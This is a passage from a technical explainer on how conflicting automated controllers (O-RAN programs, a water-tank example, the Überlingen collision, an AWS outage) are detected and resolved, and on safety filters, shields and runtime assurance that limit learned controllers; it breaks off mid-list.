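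To help operators find conflicts before installing a program, Brach del Prever and colleagues run each program alone under set conditions, record how often it issues each command and the resulting performance, and then compare the records of two programs. One of their measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they do not overlap.

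The size of the difference between two programs' commands was a poor predictor of harm. Two pairs of programs had almost the same distance between their commands, 0.98 and 1.00, but the distances between the resulting throughputs were 0.29 and 0.82. For one group of users with very light traffic, even widely different commands made almost no difference, because a small share of capacity was enough for them.

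In a follow-up, Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, used these separate records to predict what happens when two programs set the same parameter. They assumed that the last command wins and that a program counts for more if it issues commands more often:

weight of a program = (1 ÷ its interval) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ interval over all programs)

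If one program acts every 2 seconds and another every 10 seconds, the first gets a weight of 5/6. The predicted distribution is the weighted average of the distributions each program produces alone. The researchers tested this prediction on Colosseum with an energy-saving program, a throughput program and three user devices. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two programs' distributions when each runs alone, then the distance between the predicted and measured distributions.

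| Quantity | Difference between programs alone | Error, both every 1 s | Error, energy 2 s, throughput 10 s | Error, energy 10 s, throughput 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity assigned | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Throughput | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Data waiting to be sent | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The predictions for throughput were useful, with errors between a quarter and half of the difference between the programs. For data waiting to be sent, the errors exceeded that difference. On a second measure, based on the area between the curves, the errors were relatively smaller, at 0.01 to 0.03 against a difference of 0.16. The largest error, 0.45, occurred where the energy-saving program acted more often. The researchers attribute it to the fact that this program does not cut capacity below what users request. The weights are also only approximate for programs that act at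 regular intervals. If the latest command always applies and the timing offset is random, the slower program's commands are in force 10% of the time, whereas the formula gives a sixth.

More importantly, the method assumes that each program behaves the same way whether or not the other is running. Brach del Prever and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate when programs react strongly to each other. The two integral controllers on the tank are an extreme case, although the method doesn't cover their conflict because it is indirect. Each controller would hold its own level with a modest flow if it ran alone, and no one could tell from their separate records that together they drive both actuators to their limits.

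Results from real hardware are rarer. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment with a base station and five phones. The phones belonged to three slices, groups of users that each receive a share of the cell's capacity. One program adjusted the slices' shares, which never exceeded 39%. Three copies of a second program each guaranteed one phone 40% of the whole cell's capacity. All the programs followed fixed rules.

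In 17 minutes, the detector logged 147 direct conflicts, in which a guarantee was larger than its slice's share, and 49 indirect conflicts, in which the guarantees added up to more than the cell's capacity. These counts don't measure how often conflicts occur in ordinary networks, because three guarantees of 40% come to 120%, so the conflict was present every time the second program ran. The detector also ignored repeats within 20 seconds. It classed another 11 events, all repeated changes in a slice's share, as implicit conflicts, but Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that fluctuating traffic could have caused these changes without any conflict. They did not measure whether the phones' users noticed anything.

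Their experiment also shows that what equipment does can differ from the commands in the log. Over one stretch of about nine minutes, a slice's actual use exceeded its supposed maximum in 39% of the checks. The base station evidently used the maximum as a guide to dividing capacity rather than as a strict limit.

Wadud and his co-authors argue that fixed rules for detecting conflicts will not scale. They estimate that 20 programs with five shared parameters produce about 10,000 combinations to check in every control interval, but that is a light load for a modern processor. Their stronger argument is that a small change in power can show up seconds later as failed handovers, which are hard to trace back to one of hundreds of settings. On generated data and in simulation, their learned classifier sorted conflicts 3.2 times faster than rules did, with almost perfect accuracy. High accuracy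 on conflicts that researchers generated and labelled does not show that a classifier can find links nobody has thought of.

### Two conflicts without machine learning

The most serious conflicts on record occurred without machine learning. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which coordinate with each other by radio, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both planes descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

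Either the controller's instructions or the avoidance systems' instructions could have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The two systems had coordinated compatible manoeuvres, but the controller's screen did not show what they had advised, and he repeated his instruction to descend. Germany's accident investigators found that the rules on which instruction took precedence were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller instructs otherwise.

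In the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025, both sides of the conflict were automated. According to Amazon, one program made plans for the internet addresses of a widely used database service, and several identical updaters applied them. Amazon ran more than one updater so that the service could keep running if any one of them failed.

One updater became unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan, another updater had installed a much newer one. The old plan overwrote the new one. The faster updater then ran its routine clean-up of very old plans and deleted the one that had just come into force. The service's main address in that region now pointed to nothing, and the updaters could not repair it. Staff restored the address by hand after about two and a half hours, but knock-on failures in other services lasted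 well into the next day.

For the tank, the equivalent would be a late command that changes the pump's flow, followed by a clean-up that deletes that command and leaves the pump with none. Testing either updater alone would not have revealed a malfunction.

### A single owner or a fixed order

The simplest way to prevent direct conflicts is to give each actuator a single owner, the only tool whose commands reach it. Other tools can send requests to the owner. If the filling tool owns the pump, the 17,280 daily changes stop.

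This does not resolve the conflict between the two integral controllers, because each already has sole control of its actuator. Similarly, in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, only one program set the slices' shares and a different one set each phone's guarantee. For the controllers, the remedy is to have a single controller with one setpoint manage the level, speeding up the pump when the level is low and opening the drain only when it is too high. Giving one system sole control can also remove a useful safeguard. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system had sole control of the brakes during automated driving because Volvo's emergency braking was inactive.

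A fixed priority lets several tools command the same actuator but sets in advance which tool's command takes effect. Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed priority in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, using a real base station, three phones and two hand-written programs. One program favoured a priority slice, and the other split capacity evenly between slices. With one phone on each slice, both programs gave the priority slice 50%. When a third phone joined that slice, the first program's formula raised its share to 58%, while the second program kept it at 50%.

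Even this small disagreement made the network unstable. In the most variable run, one phone's throughput swung between about 10 and 24 Mbit/s. The researchers then gave the first program priority in every conflict and compared ten runs with this rule to ten without it. The rule cut the average standard deviation of throughput by 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 Mbit/s. Average throughput rose from 14.2 to 15.1 Mbit/s, but that difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The rule also meant that the second program no longer had any effect on the disputed slices.

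A fixed-priority rule works only if the order is right. Adamczyk and Kliks (2026), in *ACCoRD*, simulated a program that decides when phones switch cells and another that shifts cell boundaries to balance the load. They scored each arrangement by its dropped connections, blocked calls and phones bouncing between cells, with lower scores being better. With 57 users, the score was 303 with no priority rule, 292 when the switching program had priority, and 330 when the load-balancing program had priority. Sharma and colleagues object that fixed-priority schemes give operators no guidance on choosing the order, especially when the programs' goals change over time. Some orders are easier to justify, such as placing protection systems above normal control.

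Überlingen adds another condition. Everyone who issues or carries out commands has to know the order, including the people.

### Caution, votes and averages

An arbiter can also compare the values the tools request instead of ranking the tools. One common rule is to pick the most cautious value. If the tank's arbiter always uses the lowest requested pump flow, one working tool can stop another from flooding the site. This works as long as only one extreme is dangerous. But the town also needs water, and a faulty tool that keeps requesting zero flow will empty the tank, however many working tools request more.

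In *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026) compared rules for resolving conflicts in a simulated network of seven cells and 42 users. For the central cell, an energy-saving program requested a power of 0.01 W (10 dBm on a logarithmic scale), while a coverage program requested 40 W (46 dBm). The researchers scored each rule by the throughput of all seven cells minus a penalty for power use, then measured how far it fell short of the best possible setting, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). They averaged the results over several penalty levels.

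Always taking the lower power scored 0.046, compared with 0.665 for always taking the higher power. The lower power did well here partly because a high-power central cell interferes with its neighbours. It also met both of the study's service targets every time, although those targets strongly favoured low power.

Taking the midpoint between the requests scored 0.053, about as good as taking the lower one. Averaging can do much worse, because an intermediate setting can perform worse than either request. Total throughput was lowest at around 35 to 39 dBm, below what either program's request would give. The result also depends on the unit. Averaging in dBm gives 28 dBm, or 0.63 W, whereas averaging in watts gives about 20 W, more than thirty times as much.

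Averaging helps when several tools estimate the same thing and their errors partly cancel out, as in ERCOT's average of seven demand forecasts. The tank's two tools don't estimate the same thing, and their average of 0.35 m³/s fills the tank more slowly than the filling tool's command would and doesn't match the town's draw. With the drain shut, the average also makes the tank overflow in 333 seconds, just as the alternating commands did, though it is easier on the pump.

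Voting, too, requires tools with the same purpose. If three tools err independently in 1% of decisions, a majority of them errs in only about 0.03%. But if half of each tool's errors come from a level sensor that all three share, for example when it sticks at 5 m, all three make those errors together and the majority errs at least 0.5% of the time. Voting between tools with different purposes is even worse, because it favors the purpose that more tools serve. If the owner buys an energy-saving tool that usually agrees with the flow tool, the filling tool may never win another vote.

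### Commands that expire

None of these rules deals with stale commands, because a late command can have the highest priority or the most cautious value. Engineers can give each command an expiry time, after which the actuator ignores it or stops following it. For the tank, a 30-second lifetime allows for two missed updates and limits the rise from a stuck full-power command to 0.9 m.

When a command expires before a new one arrives, the pump needs a default action. Stopping would leave the town without water if a network fault lasted long enough, while holding the last flow would defeat the purpose of the expiry time. The clocks of the tool and the pump must also agree, because a pump whose clock runs a minute ahead will reject every command as too old.

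The check also has to happen at the moment the command is applied. Amazon's slow updater compared its plan with the one in force, but it did so too long before applying the plan. A safer design gives every command a version number and compares the numbers in the same indivisible step that writes the command, so nothing can change in between.

A new command can rely on outdated information. In Sinha and colleagues' hardware experiment, the base station rejected 11 of 207 commands because, although only moments old, they addressed phones by index numbers that had changed when the phones reconnected. The next round of commands succeeded. If an old number had belonged to another phone by then, the command could have gone to the wrong phone.

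### One calculation for all commands

Each rule so far takes the commands as the tools supply them. Joint optimisation goes back to the purposes behind the commands and calculates all the settings together. For the tank's two controllers, the calculation could minimise:

cost = a × (7 − level)² + b × (level − 6)² + c × pump flow

The constants a, b and c set how much each goal matters. If a and b are equal, the best steady level is 6.5 m, the same level at which the two integral controllers left it, but now the pump runs at 0.2 m³/s and the drain stays shut, wasting no water. If the higher target matters three times as much as the lower one, the best steady level is 6.75 m.

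Someone has to choose the constants, and suppliers have to disclose what their tools are for. *PACIFISTA* describes a single algorithm for a whole mobile network as impractical, because there are too many combinations of settings and conditions to search in real time. Some researchers instead use game theory to find a fair compromise between programs. Sharma and colleagues object that these methods assume the relationships between settings and performance are already known and follow a bell curve.

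Joint optimisation also depends on an accurate model. Almohammedi and colleagues tested an arbiter that tries out settings on a digital twin, a simulation of the live network, and applies the one that scores best. With a perfect twin, it found the best setting every time. When the twin overestimated the neighbouring cells' power by 10 dB, a factor of ten, total throughput at one low energy charge was about 53 Mbit/s, compared with about 64 Mbit/s under an improved version of the arbiter. Averaged over all the errors and charges tested, relying on the twin without checking it scored 0.159, worse than always taking the lower power.

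The improved version compares the twin's prediction with the measured result at every step and keeps a running average of the error:

new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × latest error

If the average exceeds a threshold, the arbiter switches to the best setting it has already tried on the live network. A constant error of twice the threshold triggers the switch after two steps. This version scored 0.017, the best of the eight methods.

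The test conditions favoured the arbiter. The researchers chose the threshold by its results on the same runs they used for the evaluation. The twin was exact for the first ten steps, which gave the arbiter time to find a good setting to return to, and the best setting did not change during a run. In a real network, traffic shifts through the day, so the best setting in the morning may be a poor one by the evening. Still, checking a model's predictions against measurements takes little effort, and the study makes a good case that an arbiter with a model should do it.

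### Learned arbiters

A learned arbiter replaces the fixed rule with a model trained with rewards for good outcomes. The arbiter in *ACCoRD* receives the conflicting commands and the state of the network. It can accept each command, reject it and block the sending program for 10 seconds, or move the setting one step up or down. Adamczyk and Kliks trained it for 10,000 seconds of simulated time and tested it with 36 placements of users. The table gives the average penalty, where lower is better.

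| Users | No arbiter | Priority to switching program | Priority to load balancing | Learned arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 303 | 292 | 330 | 298 |
| 76 | 424 | 413 | 449 | 403 |
| 100 | 583 | 569 | 603 | 550 |

The learned arbiter performed slightly worse than the better fixed priority in the quietest network and about 3% better than it in the busiest. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, so the small differences need confirmation, and all the results come from simulation.

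In one successful run that Adamczyk and Kliks examined, the arbiter learned to reject every conflicting command in nearly 64% of conflicts. It always rejected changes to cell boundaries, and it either rejected changes to the switching rules or made phones slower to switch. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from leaving the network unchanged. The comparison did not include a simple rule that rejects all conflicting commands, which would have tested this.

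If the arbiter rejects every command, the pump keeps running at its last flow, and the tank overflows if the pump was at full power. A learned arbiter can also fail in the same way as other learned tools, by returning a high-confidence choice for a conflict unlike any in its training. That choice then applies to every tool beneath it.

Intervening in a conflict has drawbacks, such as delay and disruption. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) therefore lets the system tolerate a conflict, postpone the decision or intervene, depending on whether the estimated benefit outweighs the drawbacks. In 30 simulated runs with four programs, there were an average of 118 conflicts per run. The system intervened in 20% of them, postponed a decision on 67% and tolerated 13%.

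The study's main result is that each intervention under the new method produced 3.9 times as much benefit as one under a policy of always intervening. But a system can score well on this measure by intervening only in the easiest cases. Per conflict, the new method produced 0.027 units of benefit, compared with 0.034 for always intervening and 0.047 for intervening whenever the estimated net benefit was positive. The same model made the decisions and estimated their benefits, so the study does not show that any of these policies improves a network. Postponing decisions also suits some equipment better than others. Two postponements took 20 milliseconds in the simulation but would take 20 seconds on the tank, which is a long wait when the pump is at full power.

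Even a good arbiter can fail when the tools agree. If the tank is at 9.8 m and every tool requests full power, the ownership, priority, caution, voting and averaging rules all pass that command to the pump, and the tank overflows in under seven seconds. Engineers can catch such a command by placing a safety filter after the arbiter to check the final command against the tank's limits.

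## Limits on what the learned tool may command

The simplest limit on a command is a fixed range. The tank's pump can physically deliver only 0 to 0.5 m³/s, and the owner can set a narrower range in software. The software check takes one line of code and needs no sensor or model of the tank, so it works however strange the learned tool's input is.

### Fixed ranges and rate limits

A range of 0.1 to 0.3 m³/s would stop a learned tool from switching the pump off or running it at full power, but not from overflowing the tank. At 0.3 m³/s the level still rises, and a half-full tank overflows after 500 seconds instead of 167. The owner would have to cap the flow at the town's draw of 0.2 m³/s to rule out an overflow, but then the tank could never refill once its level had dropped, so no fixed range can both prevent overflow and allow refilling.

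A rate limit caps the change from one command to the next. If the pump's flow may change by at most 0.02 m³/s per decision, the tool cannot switch the pump between off and full power in one step. But a tool that keeps commanding more flow still reaches full power in 15 steps, and a half-full tank overflows after about 237 seconds.

The same limit slows correct commands. Suppose the pump is at full power, the level is 8 m, and the tool orders the pump to stop. The flow falls by only 0.02 m³/s every 10 seconds, so the level would rise another 2.1 m before inflow matched the town's draw, and the tank would overflow. Engineers can let the flow fall faster than it rises, which makes sense if a flood is worse than a brief shortage. If both directions are equally dangerous, they have to accept some delay in one.

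*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) lists the limits on a tool that ran the cooling plants of two large sites. Every five minutes, the tool chose 12 settings for the chillers, which cool the water circulating through the buildings, and for the pumps and cooling towers. The table shows some of the allowed ranges at one site.

| Setting | Permitted range |
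|---|---|
| Water temperature at each chiller | 40 to 52°F (4 to 11°C) |
| Cooling tower temperature | 40 to 100°F (4 to 38°C) |
| Flow of water that carries heat to the towers | 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute (44 to 341 litres per second) |
| Chillers running | 0 to 3 |

The tool could change a setting only in fixed increments, up to a maximum step, and could not switch any chiller on or off more than once every two hours. These were among 59 rules on commands, and there were also 24 limits on later sensor readings. Luo and colleagues could guarantee only the command rules, because software can always reject a setting that is out of range, whereas future water temperatures also depend on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs.

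### A limit that depends on the water level

A safety filter takes the state of the process into account and changes a requested command as little as needed to keep the process within its limits. One common design uses a control barrier function, which measures how much room is left. Suppose the owner sets an upper limit of 9 m, one metre below the rim. The margin is:

h = 9 − level

The filter lets the pump use up at most 10% of the margin before the next decision:

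next h ≥ 0.9 × h

With the drain shut, the level rises by (pump flow − 0.2) × 10 ÷ 10 metres in 10 seconds. The next margin is therefore h − (pump flow − 0.2), and the condition becomes:

pump flow ≤ 0.2 + 0.1h

The table shows what happens when the learned tool requests full power.

| Level (m) | Margin h (m) | Pump flow after the filter (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or below | 3 or more | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.30 |
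| 8.8 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 9.5 | −0.5 | 0.15 |

The permitted rise shrinks with the margin, so the level approaches 9 m without passing it. If a disturbance pushes the level above 9 m, the filter holds the flow below the town's draw until the level comes back down. The formula is the same as the one-line controller from the first section with a setpoint of 9 m, so the pump receives the lower of the learned tool's request and that controller's command.

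Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed this approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. It is meant to keep a process within its limits if it starts there. At each decision, a computer solves a quadratic program to find the permitted commands with the smallest squared change from those requested.

With a single actuator, this reduces to the simple cap above, but with two, the smallest change may not be the best one. Suppose the level is 8 m and the tools request full pump power with the drain shut. The filter has to reduce the net inflow by 0.2 m³/s. The smallest squared change splits this equally between the pump and the drain, giving a pump flow of 0.4 m³/s and a drain flow of 0.1 m³/s, so the filter causes the system to pump in water and then drain it away. Engineers can prevent most of this waste by weighting changes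 to the drain much more heavily in the calculation.

The 10% share determines how early the filter acts. If the pump could use up the whole margin in one decision, the filter would not change a full-power request until the level reached 8.7 m, and would then have to slow the pump abruptly. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) identifies a similar drawback in filters that precompute all the states from which the process can stay within its limits. These filters typically intervene only at the edge of that set. The paper adds a single setting that makes the filter act earlier. It also offers a learned approximation for controllers with little computing time, but the safety guarantee covers only the exact calculation.

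### When the filter's information is wrong

The tank's filter keeps the level below 9 m only if the pump responds at once and the filter receives correct values for the water level and demand. The next table shows how high the water gets if one of these assumptions fails while the learned tool keeps requesting full power.

| Error | Highest level |
|---|---|
| None | Just under 9 m |
| Pump responds one minute late | About 9.5 m |
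| Sensor reads 0.5 m low | Just under 9.5 m |
| Town draws 0.1 m³/s instead of 0.2 | Just under 10 m |
| Sensor reads 1.5 m low | Overflow |

In the last case, the sensor reads 8.5 m when the water is at the rim, so the filter still permits an inflow of 0.25 m³/s, more than the town draws. A half-full tank overflows in a little over four minutes, even though the filter would log every command as meeting the condition.

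The metre between the limit and the rim is enough for either a 1 m sensor error or a demand error of 0.1 m³/s, but not both, because their effects add up. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to errors in the model of the process. If engineers know the largest possible error, they can also lower the limit to allow for it, though this leaves more storage unused. For a sensor that may read 1.5 m low, the limit would have to be 8.5 m, and lower still if demand could also fall. Detecting the faulty reading requires a separate sensor.

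In a case reported by Luo and colleagues, a thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the upper limit was 45°F. The learned tool set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe's reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it was if the pipe's thermometer was accurate. If it read low, the water was too warm even though the limit appeared to hold. Recalibrating the chiller's thermometer would also have made 47°F the wrong setting until the model learned the new relationship.

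### Looking several steps ahead

The barrier condition checks only the next decision, which is not enough for equipment that responds slowly. With the rate limit of 0.02 m³/s per decision, the level rises 2.1 m while a pump at full power slows to match the town's draw. To keep the level below 9 m, the pump has to start slowing by the time the level reaches 6.9 m.

A predictive safety filter finds this point by simulating the process. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) sets out the procedure for each decision:

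1. The filter searches for a sequence of future commands whose first command is as close as possible to the learned tool's request.
2. Every predicted state must respect the limits, and the last one must lie in a safe set, where a known controller can keep the process safe from then on.
3. The filter sends only the first command and repeats the search at the next decision.
4. If it finds no such sequence, it searches again over the steps that remain of its last valid plan. Once those steps run out, the known controller takes over.

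The condition on the last state is essential. Without it, a filter that looked only five decisions ahead would allow full power at 7.4 m, because five decisions at full power bring the tank to 8.9 m. By then, the pump could no longer slow down in time. For this tank, the safe set could be any level up to 9 m with the pump at or below 0.2 m³/s.

Predictive filters can handle slow equipment and several limits at once, but they need more computation and an accurate model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. For example, if a disturbance lifts the tank's level to 9.02 m, every sequence starts outside the limit and the search has no solution. They add a second calculation that always has a solution because it permits violations at a penalty. This calculation steers the process back to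 where the original search works. Their evidence consists of numerical examples.

A model learned from plant records may be a poor basis for such predictions. Luo and colleagues trained ten neural networks to predict the next 15 minutes of energy use and of the 24 readings that had limits. At each decision, their tool generated about 100,000 candidate commands and rejected any whose predicted reading, plus an allowance for disagreement between the networks, exceeded a limit. But the predictions from early versions of the model often didn't depend on the commands, and a filter that uses such a model can't distinguish safe commands from dangerous ones. The old rule-based controller had rarely varied its settings, so the records contained little information about the effects of other settings.

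Ordinary measures of prediction error did not reveal this problem. The team found it by changing one command at a time in the model's input and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They corrected it by choosing the model's inputs more carefully and training on data from periods when the learned tool was in control, because its commands varied more.

Long predictions are even harder. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on records from a pilot water-filtration unit in Drayton Valley, Canada, using 142 inputs. When each model had to build on its own earlier predictions, the neural networks tended to break down after about 50 to 100 steps. Models that stitched together recorded transitions did better, especially at predicting pressure at the filter membrane. The models were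 meant to provide realistic test runs for tuning a learning program. A predictive safety filter would also have to predict the effect of commands, which these models did not have to do.

### Shields

Some rules concern the order or duration of actions, and a shield enforces them over a finite list of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method using a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water enters at 1 to 2 litres per second when the inlet valve is open and leaves at 0 to 1 litre per second. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry.

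Software computes the shield in advance by solving a game in which one player chooses the valve position and the other chooses the worst inflow and outflow that the description allows. The shield forbids any action after which the second player could force a violation. In this example, it stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest inflow could add 6 litres. When the water runs low, it opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

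The shield is fast at run time because it only has to look up which actions are safe in the current state. It can give the learned tool a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield prevents every violation and forbids no more than it must, provided the description of the process is correct. If the inflow could reach 2.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overflow the tank, and the proof would not cover that case.

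The main difficulty is the number of states. The small hot-water tank already needs 602. Dividing the town's tank into 1 cm bands of level and steps of 0.01 m³/s for the pump and drain would give about 1.6 million combinations. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a shield can leave out everything irrelevant to the safety rules, such as the price of electricity. Coarser bands also reduce the number, but the shield must then be designed for the worst case within each band, so it blocks more commands.

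Recent software makes shields easier to build, at least in simulation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the description from a simulated grid world, without the user having to write or inspect it, and computes the shield once, before training. In its examples, a learning program has to avoid lava or an opponent. The tool can generate the description because the simulator's code defines exactly what can happen. The owner of a real plant has to work out the largest possible inflow some other way, and a mistake in that figure would undo the guarantee.

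### Tools that come to depend on the filter

A learned tool that trained without a filter may constantly issue commands that the filter has to change. Suppose the filling tool requests full power whenever electricity is cheap. The tank appears to work well because the filter prevents a flood, but above 6 m the filter's formula alone sets the pump's flow. The owner in effect has a one-line controller with a setpoint of 9 m. The tool's fault shows only when someone switches the filter off for maintenance or the level sensor reads too low. A log of how often the filter changes a command would reveal it earlier.

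Training with the shield in place does not necessarily teach the tool to stop making unsafe requests. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer has to decide how to score the original request, and Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. If the tool receives the reward earned by the safe replacement, training does not discourage unsafe requests, and they can become part of the tool's best strategy. If it receives a penalty instead, it can learn to avoid them without causing harm, but there is no guarantee that it will. With either option, the shield has to stay in place, and the tool also receives the action actually carried out. Otherwise it would attribute the effect of a flow of 0.22 m³/s to its request for 0.5.

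A filter can also cause integral windup, the runaway total from the previous section, and here a single controller is enough. Suppose the controller has a setpoint of 9.5 m but the filter holds the level at 9 m. If the total grows by 0.001 m³/s per decision for each metre of gap, as before, it reaches about 4.3 m³/s after a day. The operator then lowers the setpoint to 6 m:

request = 0.2 + 0.1 × (6 − 9) + 4.3 = 4.2 m³/s

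The total now shrinks by only 0.003 m³/s per decision, so the request stays above the filter's limit of 0.2 m³/s for about 3.7 hours. During that time, the level remains at 9 m despite the new setpoint.

The usual remedy, freezing the accumulated error when the actuator reaches its limit, does not work here. The pump is running at 0.2 m³/s, well below its maximum, so the controller cannot detect that the filter is blocking its command. The filter has to report the flow it sent to the pump, and the controller has to stop accumulating error while that flow differs from the one it requested. A learned tool that takes accumulated error as an input needs the same correction.

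### When no command is permitted

Two limits that are each reasonable can leave no command that satisfies both. Suppose the tank's barrier filter and the rate limit both apply, and the pump is running at full power as the level passes 6 m. At 6.3 m, the barrier condition allows at most 0.47 m³/s, but the rate limit allows no less than 0.48 m³/s.

Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* how to find such conflicts in advance for processes that respond in proportion to their commands. They also identify which conflicts tuning can remove. In the tank example, reducing the permitted share of the margin from 10% to 6% removes the conflict, because the filter then starts slowing the pump at 4 m. But no tuning would keep the tank from running dry if firefighters drew 0.8 m³/s for long enough, because the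 pump can deliver only 0.5 m³/s.

In live experiments by Luo and colleagues, the learned tool sometimes produced no command because its limits conflicted and ruled out every candidate. At other times, the old rule-based controller took sensible actions that the learned tool's limits forbade. Facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities. The team worked with the managers to find and relax the unnecessary rules. When no permitted command remained, the rule-based controller took over again.

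A filter therefore needs a defined response for when no command satisfies every limit. Engineers can rank the limits so that the tank's filter would break the rate limit, wearing the pump a little, to avoid a flood. If two limits are equally important, someone has to decide in advance which one the filter may break or what takes over.

### Limits in working plants

Most published figures for savings from learned control come from the companies involved. Luo and colleagues worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, reported results from a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant (Yokogawa, 2023) and from Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). The water-treatment figure comes from an engineer at the company RL Core, in *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025) from Amii,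 a Canadian research institute whose fellows include RL Core's founders.

| Plant | Claimed saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling, two sites | 9% and 13% of energy | Rule-based controller |
| Distillation column | 40% of steam | Manual control |
| Gas treatment | 10–15% of amine (a solvent) and steam, about 5% of power | Not stated |
| Water treatment | 10–20% gain in efficiency in some projects | Not stated |

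The cooling experiments have the most careful comparison. For three months at each site, the learned tool and the rule-based controller alternated daily, and the team compared hours with similar weather and demand. Both kept to the limits on sensor readings about equally often, though neither always did. The learned tool saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, so a midsummer test might have shown smaller savings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

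The evidence from data centres is less clear. In 2016, Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy from a system that gave recommendations. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised this claim because it was not peer reviewed or reproducible. It also cites a 2025 study reporting savings of 14–21% from learned control in a working data centre. The *Survey* does not count Google's cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues say their own algorithm is similar to the one Google used. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms' sophistication.

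In water treatment, RL Core says it agrees with a plant's operators on hard limits for quantities such as chemical concentrations and pump speeds before its tool goes live. The tool then looks for better settings within those limits. The Drayton Valley study by Coblin and colleagues, whose authors include RL Core's two founders, does not test the claimed savings, because its learning program only predicted sensor readings and did not control the plant.

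At the Fadhili plant, several learned tools jointly control the removal of acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. In its announcement, Yokogawa calls the tools coordinated but does not explain how they avoid conflicting commands. It describes the savings it reports as initial results and says a detailed evaluation is still under way.

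The ENEOS column has the longest record. In early 2022, the learned tool ran it for 35 days without a manual takeover. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports that an ENEOS manager told a 2026 conference that the tool had since been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. The 40% saving is not comparable with the cooling results, where the learned tool had to beat an automatic controller that engineers had just tuned. At ENEOS, it took over from operators who had been adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, because conventional controllers could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat.

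The manager also described the safeguards. Before the tool gained direct control, operators spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. Rule-based limits now restrict its commands, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remain active. The operators can stop the tool at any time and return the column to its conventional controls.

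## Handing control to a simpler controller

A safety filter adjusts individual commands and leaves the learned tool in charge, whereas runtime assurance, also called the Simplex architecture, can take control away from the tool. It has three parts: the learned tool, a fallback controller simple enough for engineers to verify, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers devised it in the 1990s to try out complex new controllers on running equipment, with a proven one ready to take over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large language or vision models, but the paper is a research agenda and reports no tests.

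### The check before each command

At every decision, control follows the same steps:

1. The learned tool proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the process at the next decision if the equipment carries out that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the process within its limits from the predicted state.
4. If it could, the command goes to the actuator. If not, the fallback controller takes over immediately.

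The states from which the fallback controller can succeed make up the safe region. A handover in step 4 works because the monitor made the same check one decision earlier, so the process is still in the safe region when the fallback controller takes over. The process therefore stays within its limits however bad the tool's proposals are, provided that:

- the process starts in the safe region;
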